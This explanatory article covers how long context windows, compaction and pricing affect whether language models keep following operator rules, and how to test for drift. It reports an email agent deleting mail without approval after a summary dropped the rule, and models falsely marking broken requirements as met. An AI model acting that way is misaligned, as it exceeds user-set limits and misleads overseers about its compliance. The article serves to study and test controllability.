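# Longer context windows and the control of model behavior over long sessions

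## What a context window is and how a long session can change behavior

A large language model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take into account at once. Developers measure the window in tokens, the units into which software splits text before a model processes it. The main models of late 2026 have windows of about a million tokens, or several long novels. A conversation or an automated task can run for hundreds of exchanges before filling that space. By then the model is working from a great deal of text that nobody wrote as an instruction, and its deployers may find it harder to keep the model to the rules they set at the start.

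The developer is the company that trains the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The operator is the business or person who deploys that model in a product and decides how it should behave there. The user is whoever types into the product, often a customer or employee of the operator. Operators instruct the model mainly through the system prompt, which is text that software places before the conversation and normally keeps there throughout. A turn is one message and the model's reply. A session is one continuous conversation with a shared history, or one run of an agent, which is a model that acts through tools such as a web browser or an email program.

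### Tokens and the growth of the window

Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts a token at about four characters and 100 tokens at 60 to 80 English words, which fits the usual rule of thumb of three quarters of a word per token. The ratio depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The vendor AI Toolbox estimates that a million tokens hold only about 555,000 words under the tokenizer Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4.7. If that is right, the same documents take up about a third more of the window than the rule of thumb predicts.

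Everything in a request counts toward the context window's limit. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* lists the system prompt, every message, attached documents and images, tool definitions and tool results. The reply and any reasoning the model writes before it also count. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes one model with a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input, and a reply can be up to 128,000 tokens long.

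OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had a context window of about 2,000 tokens, as Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues note in *When Refusals Fail* (2025). That is some 1,500 words, too few for a long session. By 2024 Google promised up to 1 million tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to TechTarget's *What Google Gemini AI updates mean for software developers*. The models that Hadeliya and colleagues tested in 2025 varied widely: 128,000 tokens for DeepSeek-V3.1, 400,000 for GPT-5, 1 million for GPT-4.1-nano and 2 million for Grok 4 Fast. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 200,000, and the company moved its 1-million-token window from limited to general release with *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*.

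In the second half of 2026, the leading models have context windows of about 1 million tokens. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), a model card from July, gives a window of up to 1 million. 杨 (2026), in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, reported for the Chinese technology site DoNews that input, reasoning and output in Gemini 4 Argon share one window of that size. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a software directory entry, lists 1,050,000 for OpenAI's November model, the same figure that OpenAI publishes for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have 1 million, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*. The window grew about five-hundredfold in four years and has since stayed, in most leading models, roughly where Google had put it in 2024, while a million tokens has become ordinary.

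A model's context window may be smaller in some products than the advertised number. Anthropic gives Claude Opus 4.6 a window of 1 million tokens in its programming tool Claude Code, 500,000 in ordinary chat on paid plans, and 200,000 in Cowork. Models also don't use every part of a full window equally well. Anthropic warns customers that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, an effect engineers call context rot.

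### The history as an input

A chat model carries nothing over from one turn to the next by itself. The software around it sends the entire history again each time, with the new message at the end, and the model computes its reply from that. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write the step in a form that comes to this:

reply = M(H ⊕ x)

Here M is the model, H the history so far, x the new message, and ⊕ the joining of one text to another. The reply then becomes part of H, and the next turn starts from the longer text. If every turn adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 100,000 tokens at turn 100, and a little over 5 million across the whole session. (Caching makes this rereading cheaper, but cached tokens take up as much of the window as any others.)

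An agent repeats the same loop without waiting for a user, because each tool result is also added to H. The number of turns is therefore a poor measure of a session's length. Wang and colleagues assembled test histories of about 100,000 tokens each from three kinds of record. The histories stitched together from ordinary chats contained 257 user messages on average, while those of a tool-using agent contained nine. Those of a research agent contained only one, a question, and the agent's own searching and reading filled the rest.

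The developer's software adds some of the text in the context window. For some models, Anthropic inserts regular updates on how many tokens remain. Its newer models also keep their reasoning from earlier turns in the history by default, while many older ones dropped it. Two models with the same window size and the same conversation may therefore receive different inputs.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, describe the reply at turn t as a draw from a probability distribution:

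P<sub>θ</sub>(y | x<sub><t</sub>)

This is the probability of the reply y given everything that came before turn t. The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers set in training, which stay the same during a session. Suppose the same request gets one kind of response at turn 2 and reliably gets another at turn 200, with the model and its settings unchanged. Chance in the sampling cannot explain a reliable difference, so the cause must be in the history. The operator wrote very little of that history. It contains old requests, pasted documents, and the model's own earlier replies, and any of those replies can serve as a precedent for the next one.

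### Trained dispositions and written instructions

Control over a model comes partly from training. A developer can train a model to refuse help with fraud, for example, or to ask before doing something irreversible. Those dispositions are stored in the model's parameters, θ, so they are present in every session even if nobody mentions them. But an instruction such as "reply only in French" exists only in the text the model receives, and is lost if that text is removed.

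A written rule has no effect unless training has disposed the model to follow written rules, and a trained disposition appears only in how the model responds to a particular history. Dispositions can therefore also shift as the context grows, even though no parameter has changed. Hadeliya and colleagues found that as they added filler text, one model refused harmful requests more often and another refused them less often.

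Dongre and colleagues draw a related line between context drift, in which relevant information in the active context goes missing or becomes corrupted, and alignment drift, in which behavior departs from the policies or values that someone intended. Either can happen alone. A well-trained model will break a rule that is no longer in front of it, and a model with every word of its instructions intact may still start to ignore them. (Drift need not keep growing, either. In their own tests, on older models and short conversations, it levelled off.)

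The instructions most at risk over a long session are standing rules, which papers call side constraints. In the definition that Wang and colleagues use, such a rule governs how the model carries out a task and stays in force until someone revises or revokes it or its scope ends. Take it away and the main task is still there, looking complete. They sort these rules by what they bind:

- what the system does ("show me each draft before sending it")
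- what it reveals ("leave salaries out of anything that goes to clients")
- how it works ("check the calendar before proposing a time")
- which of several acceptable answers it picks ("prefer trains to flights")
- the form of the output ("keep replies under 100 words")

The examples in brackets are invented for an office assistant, but they show how little the rules resemble the task they apply to.

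### An assistant in a mailbox

Suppose a firm deploys an office assistant with tools to list, read and delete email. An employee asks it to go through a crowded inbox and suggest deletions, but tells it not to delete anything until the employee confirms.

Wang and colleagues ran nearly this experiment after a reported incident in which an agent deleted someone's email. Their agent used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose parameters anyone can download. The rule was "don't act until I tell you to". Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the software replaced it with a summary. A scripted message such as "continue" then prompted the agent to resume, but did not authorize it to delete anything.

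The case is useful because an assistant can lose the rule and still have a task that makes sense. "Clean up the inbox" is a sensible instruction on its own, so an assistant that has only that half of the request will look diligent while it deletes emails without approval. The window also fills quickly. At 300 tokens an email, reading about 330 emails takes up 100,000 tokens, nearly all of them written by people who don't know about the rule. Breaches are easy to count because each one is a deletion without approval.

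Counting is what turns controllability into something an operator can measure. Controllability is how reliably the operator's instructions and the developer's safeguards determine what the model does, and for a single rule at a single session length L it is a rate:

C(L) = tests at length L in which the model obeys the rule ÷ all tests at length L

A single session in which the model obeys is weak evidence about this rate, because the model samples its reply from a distribution. C(L) also applies only to the length tested, so a figure from short test conversations is no evidence about a session of 500,000 tokens.

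A high compliance rate can also overstate the rule's effect, because some models would hold off deleting email without being told to. Wang and colleagues control for this by running the same history with and without the rule and asking the model to choose between an action that obeys it and one that does not. If the model picks the obedient action 90 percent of the time with the rule and 70 percent without it (made-up numbers), the rule accounts for 20 points and the model's own habits for the rest. When a rule guards against permanent deletion, even 98 percent compliance leaves two in every hundred employees with missing mail.

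### Dilution

The employee's rule can lose influence in two ways. One is dilution, in which the rule stays in the context word for word but affects the model less as the text around it grows. The rule is about a dozen tokens long, so it makes up a little over 1 percent of a 1,000-token history but only about one part in 8,000 of a 100,000-token history.

Share of the text is a crude guide to influence, since models can pick out a short phrase from a very long document. Still, there is a reason to expect some pressure. Most current models work by attention: for each new token, the model computes a score for every earlier token and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. In the usual form, a token with score s has a weight proportional to e<sup>s</sup>. Take one rule token with score s among n others that all score zero. Its weight is

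e<sup>s</sup> ÷ (e<sup>s</sup> + n)

To keep that weight at one half, s must equal the natural logarithm of n, so a history one hundred times longer requires a score about 4.6 higher. A rule's score must therefore rise as the history grows for the rule to keep the same weight. This calculation does not predict any particular failure, because a model can learn to give higher scores to text that matters, and a real model runs many attention calculations in parallel.

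How far back an instruction sits may matter separately from how much text the context holds. Hadeliya and colleagues found that filler did more harm after the task description than before it, and they suggest that models rarely attend across very large gaps during training. In the mailbox example, the emails come after the rule, which is the more harmful order.

### Deletion and the compaction trigger

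Deletion removes the rule from the model's input entirely. Some text must eventually be removed in a long session, because Anthropic's interface returns an error instead of a reply if the input alone exceeds the window. Some chat products drop the oldest messages first, which would remove the employee's rule before any of the emails. Long agent runs more commonly use compaction, which replaces the older part of the history with a shorter version, usually a model-written summary.

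Compaction starts when the history reaches a set fraction of the window. In symbols, the software compacts when

ℓ(H) ≥ α × L<sub>max</sub>

where ℓ(H) is the length of the history in tokens, L<sub>max</sub> is the window size and α is the fraction. The product on the right is the compaction threshold. Wang and colleagues set theirs at 100,000 tokens to represent about 80 percent of a 128,000-token window. With α at 0.8, a window of 1 million gives a threshold of 800,000. Operators and developers can choose lower values, and Anthropic has Claude Sonnet 5 compact at 500,000 tokens in Cowork although its window there is 1 million, which makes α one half. There is a ceiling too, because the reply needs room. On GPT-6 Astra the input limit falls at 88 percent of the window, so a trigger at 95 percent would never fire in time.

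In one of the mailbox sessions, the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam email but left out the need for approval, so that rule was no longer in the agent's context. In the next message, the user told the agent to carry on, and it deleted ten emails. The agent deleted email without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions after compaction and in none before it.

Whether compaction can delete a rule depends on where the rule is placed. The firm typed its rule into the chat, where it could be both diluted and deleted. In the system prompt, the same sentence could still have been diluted, but it would have been largely safe from deletion because software normally sends the system prompt again in full after each compaction. A summary can't remove trained dispositions, though it can remove the facts that would have triggered them.

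The two failures also need different checks. An operator can read a summary to see whether it includes the rule, but dilution doesn't show in the text, so the operator has to look for it in the model's behavior.

A larger window lowers the risk that a summary drops an instruction, but raises the risk that the instruction loses influence among the surrounding text. Suppose a session produces a million tokens of new text, and each summary leaves 5,000 tokens. With a threshold of 100,000, the software compacts ten times, and the employee's rule is lost if any of those summaries omits it. With a threshold of 800,000, it compacts only once, but before then the rule has to keep influencing the model amid up to eight times as much text. A summary that keeps the rule should, if anything, strengthen its influence, because the same dozen tokens are then among only 5,000.

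## What a longer window costs and how it is sold

Much of the bill also depends on the compaction threshold. Developers charge for every token a model reads, and each call (one request to the model and its reply) includes the whole history. An operator who summarizes at 800,000 tokens therefore pays far more for the late calls in a session than one who summarizes at 100,000. For some models, developers also charge a long-context premium, which is a higher rate per token on any request that exceeds a set length. As of December 2026, OpenAI still charges this premium on its top models, while Anthropic and Google have dropped it from their newest.

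### Why long inputs cost more to serve

Attention accounts for part of the expense. Each attention calculation scores every token against all the earlier ones, so a text of n tokens takes about n²/2 scores. A request of 900,000 tokens is a hundred times as long as one of 9,000 and takes ten thousand times as many scores.

The whole cost doesn't grow that fast, since each token also has to pass through the model's parameters, and that work is the same wherever the token sits. A standard estimate of the arithmetic operations for one token with t tokens before it is

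2P + 4Ldt

where P is the number of parameters the model uses per token, L the number of layers and d the total width of the attention calculations in a layer. Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters, 60 layers and a width of 8,192. The first term is 200 billion operations. The second is about 2 million for every earlier token, so it overtakes the first after roughly 100,000 tokens, and the 900,000th token takes about ten times as much arithmetic as the first. Real models often do better. Many let most of their layers attend only to nearby text, which shrinks the second term, and the leading developers don't publish enough about their designs for outsiders to work out the true figure.

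A longer window also takes more memory. To avoid recomputing the history for every new word of a reply, the server stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each past token in each layer. If the invented model stores 2,048 such numbers per token and layer, at two bytes each, it needs a quarter of a megabyte per token and about 220 gigabytes at 900,000 tokens. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes. One long session can use memory that would have served many short ones.

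Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context* (2025) cites "increased computational requirements" as the reason for charging more for long prompts.

### Prompt caching

The keys and values for a token depend only on the text up to that point, so the server can reuse them if the next call begins with the same history. This is called prompt caching, and developers pass on part of the saving. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, reading a token from the cache costs a tenth of the normal input price on most Claude models. Writing it to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal price if the cache is to last five minutes, or twice the normal price for an hour.

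The discount has grown on the newest models. A cached token costs a twentieth of the input price on Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI charges a tenth on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and a twentieth on its November successor ($0.40 per million tokens against $8). In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) called the lower rate great news for longer agent sessions. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google also charges $4.50 per hour for every million tokens it keeps in the cache.

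Caching saves money only if the next call arrives before the cache expires. Suppose an employee using a five-minute cache goes to lunch in the middle of a 900,000-token session on Opus 5.5. If they had kept working, the history would have cost $0.18 on the next call. After lunch it costs $4.50, because the server has to process and store all of it again.

Some products have no cached rate. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists none for Gemini 3.8 Live, a model for spoken conversation, and the company bills the tokens of all past turns again at every new turn. Audio takes 25 tokens a second, so an hour of talk comes to 90,000 tokens, which would cost 27 cents if billed once at the audio input price of $3 per million (applied here to both speakers). If the hour consists of 120 half-minute turns, the operator pays for about 5.4 million tokens, or $16.

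### Price schemes from Gemini 1.5 to late 2026

Google charged higher rates for long prompts before Anthropic did. It doubled the input price of Gemini 1.5 Flash for prompts above 128,000 tokens. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the threshold was 200,000 tokens, above which the input price rose from $1.25 to $2.50 per million tokens and the output price from $10 to $15.

Anthropic introduced its own premium on August 12, 2025, when it raised the window of Claude Sonnet 4 from 200,000 tokens to a million. For requests below 200,000 tokens, the price stayed at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Above that, it was $6 and $22.50. Anthropic told developers that the higher rate applied to every token in the request, not only to those past the threshold. According to a later version of its documentation, cached tokens also counted toward the 200,000, so operators could not use caching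 to stay under it. Willison (2025) noted that access was at first limited to customers who had bought at least $400 in credits.

On March 13, 2026, Anthropic ended the premium for long requests to Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens at any length, so the input price of a long request is half what it was with Sonnet 4. Willison wrote the same day that this surprised him, because OpenAI still charged more above 272,000 tokens for GPT-5.4, and Google above 200,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

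These are the main prices in December 2026, in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Output | Long requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | 40 | same rate |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 20 | same rate |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 10 | same rate |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 | 40 | 16 and 60 above 272,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 50 | 20 and 75 above 272,000 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4 | 20 | same rate |
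| Gemini 4 Neon | 3 | 15 | same rate |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 12 | 4 and 18 above 200,000 |

Anthropic's flat rate covers Claude 4.6 and all later models, including Fable 5.2, whose price appears in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The 4.5 models have no long-context rate because Anthropic offers them only up to 200,000 tokens, according to *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a rate card in force since August 31.

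OpenAI lists the price step at 272,000 tokens on its page for GPT-6 Astra, and TrustList gives the same step for GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's pricing is less clear. Its Gemini 4 price table has a single rate, but a nearby footnote still mentions long-context rates above 200,000 tokens, which may be why price trackers disagree. *Gemini API Pricing* (2026), a guide from the software vendor Puter, reads the table as most people would, with one rate for Gemini 4 Argon at any prompt length and a price step only for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Argon's price also just doubled when a half-price promotion ended on November 30.

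OpenAI's price step, like Anthropic's old one, reprices the entire request. CloudZero, which sells cost-tracking software, calculates that a GPT-6 Astra request with 272,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens costs about $3.72, and that adding 8,000 input tokens raises the cost to $7.10. The operator therefore pays $3.38 for the added tokens, or more than $400 per million.

### Access by plan

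Subscribers rarely see a price per token, and the length of their context window depends on their plan. Since March 2026, Anthropic has included Opus 4.6's million-token window in Claude Code on its Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise plans, but not on Pro. On the four included plans, the long window had previously required extra usage on top of the subscription. It became the default, so users got longer sessions without asking for them.

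OpenAI promised GPT-6 Astra to all ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users. It warns that long context may cost extra in ChatGPT Work, its product for delegated tasks, but it exempts people who sign in to Codex, its programming agent, with a ChatGPT account. Programmers run some of the longest agent sessions, and neither company charges them separately for length on these subscriptions.

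In Google's developer service, prompts to the Flash models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash with its million-token window, are free within rate limits. In exchange, Google may use the content to improve its products. Gemini 3.1 Pro is available only to paying customers.

Anthropic also rents out whole agent sessions through a service called Claude Managed Agents. It charges the normal token prices plus $0.08 for each hour a session runs, and idle time is free. An operator who leaves a session open all week therefore pays almost entirely for tokens.

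### The cost of one long session

Consider an agent that makes 90 calls, each adding 10,000 tokens to the history. The last call has an input of 900,000 tokens. Total input is

10,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 90) = 40.95 million tokens

Without caching, the session's input costs $123 at a flat $3 per million tokens. Under Anthropic's 2025 scheme, the same input costs $239, because the first 20 calls, each with up to 200,000 tokens, cost $6 in total and the other 70 are billed at double the rate.

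Now suppose the software compacts the history to 10,000 tokens whenever it reaches 200,000. That happens four times, after calls 20, 39, 58 and 77. Total input falls to 10.2 million tokens, including the 800,000 that the model reads to write the summaries, and the session costs $31. No call crosses the threshold, so the premium never applies.

With caching, each call pays the storage rate for its new tokens and the cached rate for the rest. The table shows both versions of the session, rounded to the dollar:

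| Price scheme | Whole history kept | Compacted at 200,000 | Saved by compacting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat $3, no caching | $123 | $31 | $92 |
| 2025 premium, no caching | $239 | $31 | $209 |
| Flat $3, caching at a tenth | $15 | $6 | $9 |
| 2025 premium, caching at a tenth | $29 | $6 | $23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, caching | $13 | $7 | $6 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, caching | $46 | $13 | $33 |

The caching figures assume that the cache never expires between calls. If it expired before every call, the operator would pay the storage rate on the full history each time, and the flat-price session would cost $154, more than it would without caching.

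Caching affects the bill more than the premium does. At the flat price, caching reduces what compaction saves from $92 to $9, which is unlikely to matter for a task that takes an agent several hours. Willison was also right about long sessions. The cost of the uncompacted session fell by more than half, from $96 on GPT-6 Astra to $46 on GPT-6.2 Astra, while the list price fell by a fifth.

### Demand for long windows

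Developers compete on the length of the context window. When Anthropic reached a million tokens in 2025, Willison described the company in *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context* (2025) as catching up with Google and OpenAI. In its announcement, Anthropic promised agents that would stay coherent across hundreds of tool calls and quoted a customer, iGent AI, on programming sessions lasting several days.

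In its March 2026 announcement, Anthropic went further and told customers that the "lossy summarization, and context clearing" of earlier long-context work "are no longer needed". This is true for a session that fits in the window with room to spare. The 90-call session fits, but ten more calls would fill the window. In the same announcement, Anthropic promises Claude Code users only fewer compactions. It is also more cautious in practice, since it compacts Sonnet 5 at half the window in Cowork and warns developers about context rot.

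Nine customer testimonials accompany the announcement. One customer complains that an agent searching logs and source code would use 100,000 tokens, then compaction would start and "details vanish". Another says its agents now "run for hours without forgetting what they read on page one". Both concern the same deletion that removed the approval rule in the mailbox experiment, and there is no reason to doubt that customers dislike it. But Anthropic chose the quotations, and the two with numbers are hard to interpret.

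The first customer reports a 15 percent decrease in compactions. If every session had moved to a window five times as large, with the threshold raised to match, compactions should have fallen by at least 80 percent, so perhaps only some of the customer's traffic uses the longer window. The second customer raised its window from 200,000 to 500,000 tokens and found that the agent used fewer tokens overall. In the 90-call example, the same change roughly doubles total input, from 10 million tokens to 22 million. For the customer's total input to fall, its agent would have had to make about twice as many calls at the lower limit, redoing work whose results the summaries had lost. An agent that kept repeating the same debugging steps would do this. The customer may also have counted only new tokens.

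Several of the other testimonials are about large documents. Eve, which makes software for plaintiffs' lawyers, wants to check a 400-page deposition against the rest of a case file, and the makers of the Devin Review agent want to load a large code change in one piece. A job like that may take only one request or a few, so a standing rule has little time to lose its effect. The 2025 premium also added little to the cost of such a job. A single request of 900,000 tokens costs $2.70 in input at the flat rate of $3 per million and $5.40 under the premium, an extra $2.70, whereas the premium added $117 to the uncached 90-call session. When Anthropic removed the premium, nearly all of the benefit per job therefore went to long sessions, although much of the advertised demand was for long documents.

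### The seller's interest in more tokens

A developer that charges by the token takes in more revenue when customers keep their whole history. At the flat $3 without caching, it takes in four times as much from the uncompacted session as from the compacted one, and with caching about two and a half times as much. It also has to do more computation, so the effect on profit is unclear.

If selling tokens were the whole motive, OpenAI's marketing would be odd. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks in fewer tokens with fewer retries, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results with fewer output tokens. Customers compare the cost of a finished task, so a developer whose model wastes tokens risks losing them to one whose model doesn't. (Output also costs five times as much as input on these models, and a promise about output tokens leaves the history as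 long as before.)

Anthropic's price cut looks more like a response to competition than an attempt to charge more for each session. The company halved its input price for long requests while both main rivals still charged a higher rate for them, and Google then dropped the higher rate with Gemini 4. Lower serving costs could also explain these changes, and Anthropic gave no reason in its announcement. Competition has not forced every developer to follow, since OpenAI has kept its higher rate through at least two generations of models. Developers do face commercial pressure to offer longer windows, but nothing in these prices or announcements suggests that any of them sold longer sessions while knowing that its models obeyed rules less well in them.

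### Recall scores and obedience

Anthropic cites one number to support its claim that the long window works. Opus 4.6 scored 78.3 percent on MRCR v2, the highest among leading models at a million tokens. MRCR tests recall by scattering several nearly identical requests through a long conversation and asking the model to reproduce the reply to one of them, such as the third poem about a given subject. This is harder than finding a single odd sentence in a long text, because the model has to tell similar passages apart and keep track of their order.

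Passing a recall test is also very different from obeying a rule. In a recall test, the final question specifies what to look for, but a standing rule has to take effect when nobody mentions it. In the mailbox example, the equivalent test would be to ask the agent, after 900,000 tokens of email, what the employee had said about deleting things. An agent could answer perfectly and still start deleting when told to continue, because that instruction doesn't prompt it to look for the rule. Obedience takes at least two steps beyond recall. The model must recognize that the rule applies to what it is about to do, and it must give the rule priority over the more recent instruction to continue.

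A low recall score is therefore more informative than a high one. If a model can't find an instruction when asked for it, an operator should not expect the model to follow it unprompted, unless the model would have behaved that way anyway. A high score rules out only one cause of failure, the inability to find the instruction. Even the best score at the time, 78.3 percent, was more than 20 points short of perfect.

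In the nine testimonials, no customer mentions a limit on what an agent may do. Seven concern what the agent can read, remember or find. The other two are about staying on task. The customer that went to 500,000 tokens reports better efficiency and "more focus on the goal at hand", and another, which works with spreadsheets, credits the long window with maintaining "task adherence". But an agent can keep to its task and still break a limit, as the mailbox agent did when it deleted ten emails without approval.

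### The premium as a brake on length

The 2025 premium gave operators a financial reason to keep sessions short, apart from any concern about control. Once a session passed 200,000 tokens, the input price of every later call doubled, so many operators would have compacted the context or started a new session before then. Drift that sets in only at 500,000 tokens would therefore have been rare in their products, and they would have had little reason to test for it.

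With a flat per-token price, long sessions still cost more, but the price no longer jumps at a particular length. On Opus 5.5 with caching, a call with 900,000 tokens of history costs $0.18 more than one with none. Because the cost rises gradually, users no longer see a sudden increase that might make them stop and think. Subscribers whose plan includes the long window may notice nothing until they reach a usage limit.

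OpenAI's prices still jump at 272,000 tokens, 26 percent of the window, so the cheapest policy for a long session on GPT-6.2 Astra is to compact the history just before it reaches that length. In the example this saves $33, or about 70 percent of the bill, but it risks losing the employee's rule in one of four summaries. At Anthropic's prices an operator can avoid all four summaries for $6, but then has to rely on the model still following the rule after 900,000 tokens. OpenAI presumably set its threshold to suit its own costs and revenue, and there is no reason to expect the model to follow instructions best at the cheapest session length.

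## Testing whether instructions hold as a session grows

An operator who keeps the whole history needs to measure how well the model still follows its rules late in a session, because price lists and recall scores don't show this. The operator can do so by keeping the rules in place as sessions grow and checking compliance at several lengths. Researchers have run such tests since at least 2024, mostly on sessions far shorter than current context windows, and their results disagree. Some models start to break a rule within ten turns, while others still follow theirs after 50.

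### How to run a drift test

The test should hold everything constant except the length of the session. For the mailbox assistant, it could go like this:

1. Write down the rule and a check that a program can apply. "No deletion before approval" is easy, because the program only has to look for a delete command in the log.
2. Switch compaction off, and confirm that the rule is still in the input at every length. Otherwise a summary that drops the rule would look like drift.
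3. Fill the history with the sort of text the product really handles, in this case emails and tool results.
4. At set depths, say 10,000, 100,000, 400,000 and 800,000 tokens, copy the session and send the copy a probe, which is a message that gives the model an opportunity to break the rule. "Continue" would do. Then discard the copy.
5. Send the same probe in a fresh session that holds the rule and just enough email for the request to make sense.
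6. Repeat the probes without the rule, to see what the model does by habit.

Drift at length L is then the difference between two compliance rates:

drift(L) = C(fresh) − C(L)

A comparison with fresh sessions is easy to leave out. If an assistant deletes mail without approval in a tenth of both long and fresh sessions, shortening the sessions won't fix the problem. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on steering a model's style, includes this control by making ten requests in one conversation and also making each one alone. From turn 2 onward, replies in the conversation scored 0.65 points lower than replies to the same requests made alone.

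The copies matter because a probe can change the session. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, asked models on a copy to restate the rule they were supposed to be following. In the live session, the answer would have put the rule back into the recent text, where it would have acted as a reminder. Their seven models failed 79 times, and in 70 of those cases the model could still state the rule correctly. (One model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced 43 of the 70.)

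Asking an assistant whether it remembers its instructions is therefore a poor check, and so is asking whether it complied. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, had models revise research proposals that had to meet fixed requirements, and then list those requirements at the end. A judge found 282 departures from the requirements among five commercial models. In their lists, the models marked the requirement as met in 223 of these cases and flagged none of the departures.

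Some rules need a judge, usually another model, because no program can decide whether a reply is polite or a proposal stays within its budget. Kruthof had two models score the same runs from 0 to 4, and GPT-5.4 gave scores about half a point lower than Claude Opus 4.6. But both sets of scores fell by nearly the same amount when users pressed for changes. An operator can therefore use one fixed judge to compare compliance at different points in a session, though the judge's score may differ from the true compliance rate. Human raters in the same study flagged 61 of 486 requirements as stretched or broken, while the model judge flagged 26.

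The test also has to keep the number of rules fixed. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that the share of faultless replies fell as the number of rules in a single prompt rose from 10 to 160, even without a long conversation.

### One prohibition over 25 turns

In an early study, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues had pairs of chatbots talk to each other under system prompts. They found significant drift from those prompts within eight rounds in Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5. Both models are long out of date, but the researchers' proposed explanation, that attention to the system prompt decays as the exchange grows, is still in use.

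*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) describes a larger test, with 4,416 trials on 12 models. In each trial, the model helps engineers investigate an outage. At turn 2 it reads a policy file with eight formatting rules, three about what every reply must contain and five about what to avoid. The user makes a few specific requests, then mostly tells the model to carry on. Between turn 5 and turn 25, the user asks for a detailed report, and a program checks the reply against all eight rules.

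Mistral Large 3, a model from the French company Mistral AI, showed the largest fall. The table gives the percentage of its reports that complied, out of 30 at each depth:

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| End with an audit tag | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| No bullet points | 73 | 33 | 20 |
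| No code blocks | 100 | 77 | 53 |
| No headers | 100 | 93 | 87 |
| No first person | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| No "however" | 100 | 97 | 100 |

Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay and requirements persist, but the fall from 73 to 33 percent was for one rule in one model. Of the other four prohibitions, only the ban on code blocks was broken much more often as the session grew. Models didn't always follow requirements either. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 included the incident number every time but ended fewer than half its reports with the audit tag, even at turn 5. Google's Gemma 4 31B hardly changed, with two violations in 363 trials. Gamage gives rule-by-rule results for only these three models and one from Nvidia.

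In other experiments, prohibitions held up relatively well. Models in Kruthof's tests broke them less often than any other type of requirement, in 2.5 percent of checks, compared with 19.8 percent for limits on resources. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an experiment by Mittal in which a demanding second task made models worse at following many formatting rules but barely affected how well they followed prohibitions.

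A better guess is that a rule is at risk when the request encourages what the rule forbids. Bullet points and code extracts suit a long incident report, but nothing about such a report requires the word "however". By that reasoning, the mailbox rule is fragile, since an inbox full of spam and an instruction to carry on both encourage deletion. However, Gamage tested only formatting, not whether rules about real actions decay at similar rates.

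### Dilution or precedent

Gamage attributes the decline to dilution, in which the policy file stays at turn 2 while text accumulates after it. The rival explanation is that the model imitates its own earlier replies. Compliance with the rule to begin replies with "STATUS:" would then reinforce itself, because each compliant reply gives the model a visible example to copy. A reply that follows the rule against bullet points looks like any other text and provides no such example, but a violation does, so violations of that rule would reinforce themselves.

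Gamage objects that precedent should have kept compliance with every requirement near 100 percent from early on, and in some models it didn't. But precedent can preserve failures as well as successes. Qwen left out the audit tag about half the time at turn 5, and each omission became an example of a reply without it, so its poor record on that rule fits the precedent account rather well.

A second arm of the experiment was meant to isolate the effect of extra text. Gamage added about 10,000 tokens describing 20 cloud-computing tools for the last nine turns, or from the start in the shortest sessions. With the extra text, Mistral's compliance with the rule against bullet points was 50 percent instead of 73 at turn 5, unchanged at turns 13 and 25, and slightly higher at turn 16. If volume alone diluted the rule, compliance should have fallen at every depth. But Qwen reacted strongly, complying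 in only about a tenth of its reports from turn 5 on.

Gamage replaced the tool descriptions in two further models with neutral ones at least as long. Gamage estimated that the amount of text explained 38 percent of the effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B. The content of the added text seems to matter as much as its length, so an operator's test should use real product traffic rather than random filler.

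*IHDec* (2026), a paper on conflicts between system prompts and users, gives some evidence that models follow precedents set earlier in a conversation. Models followed the system prompt least when users had contradicted it twice, and the paper links this to the conversation history reinforcing the format users had asked for.

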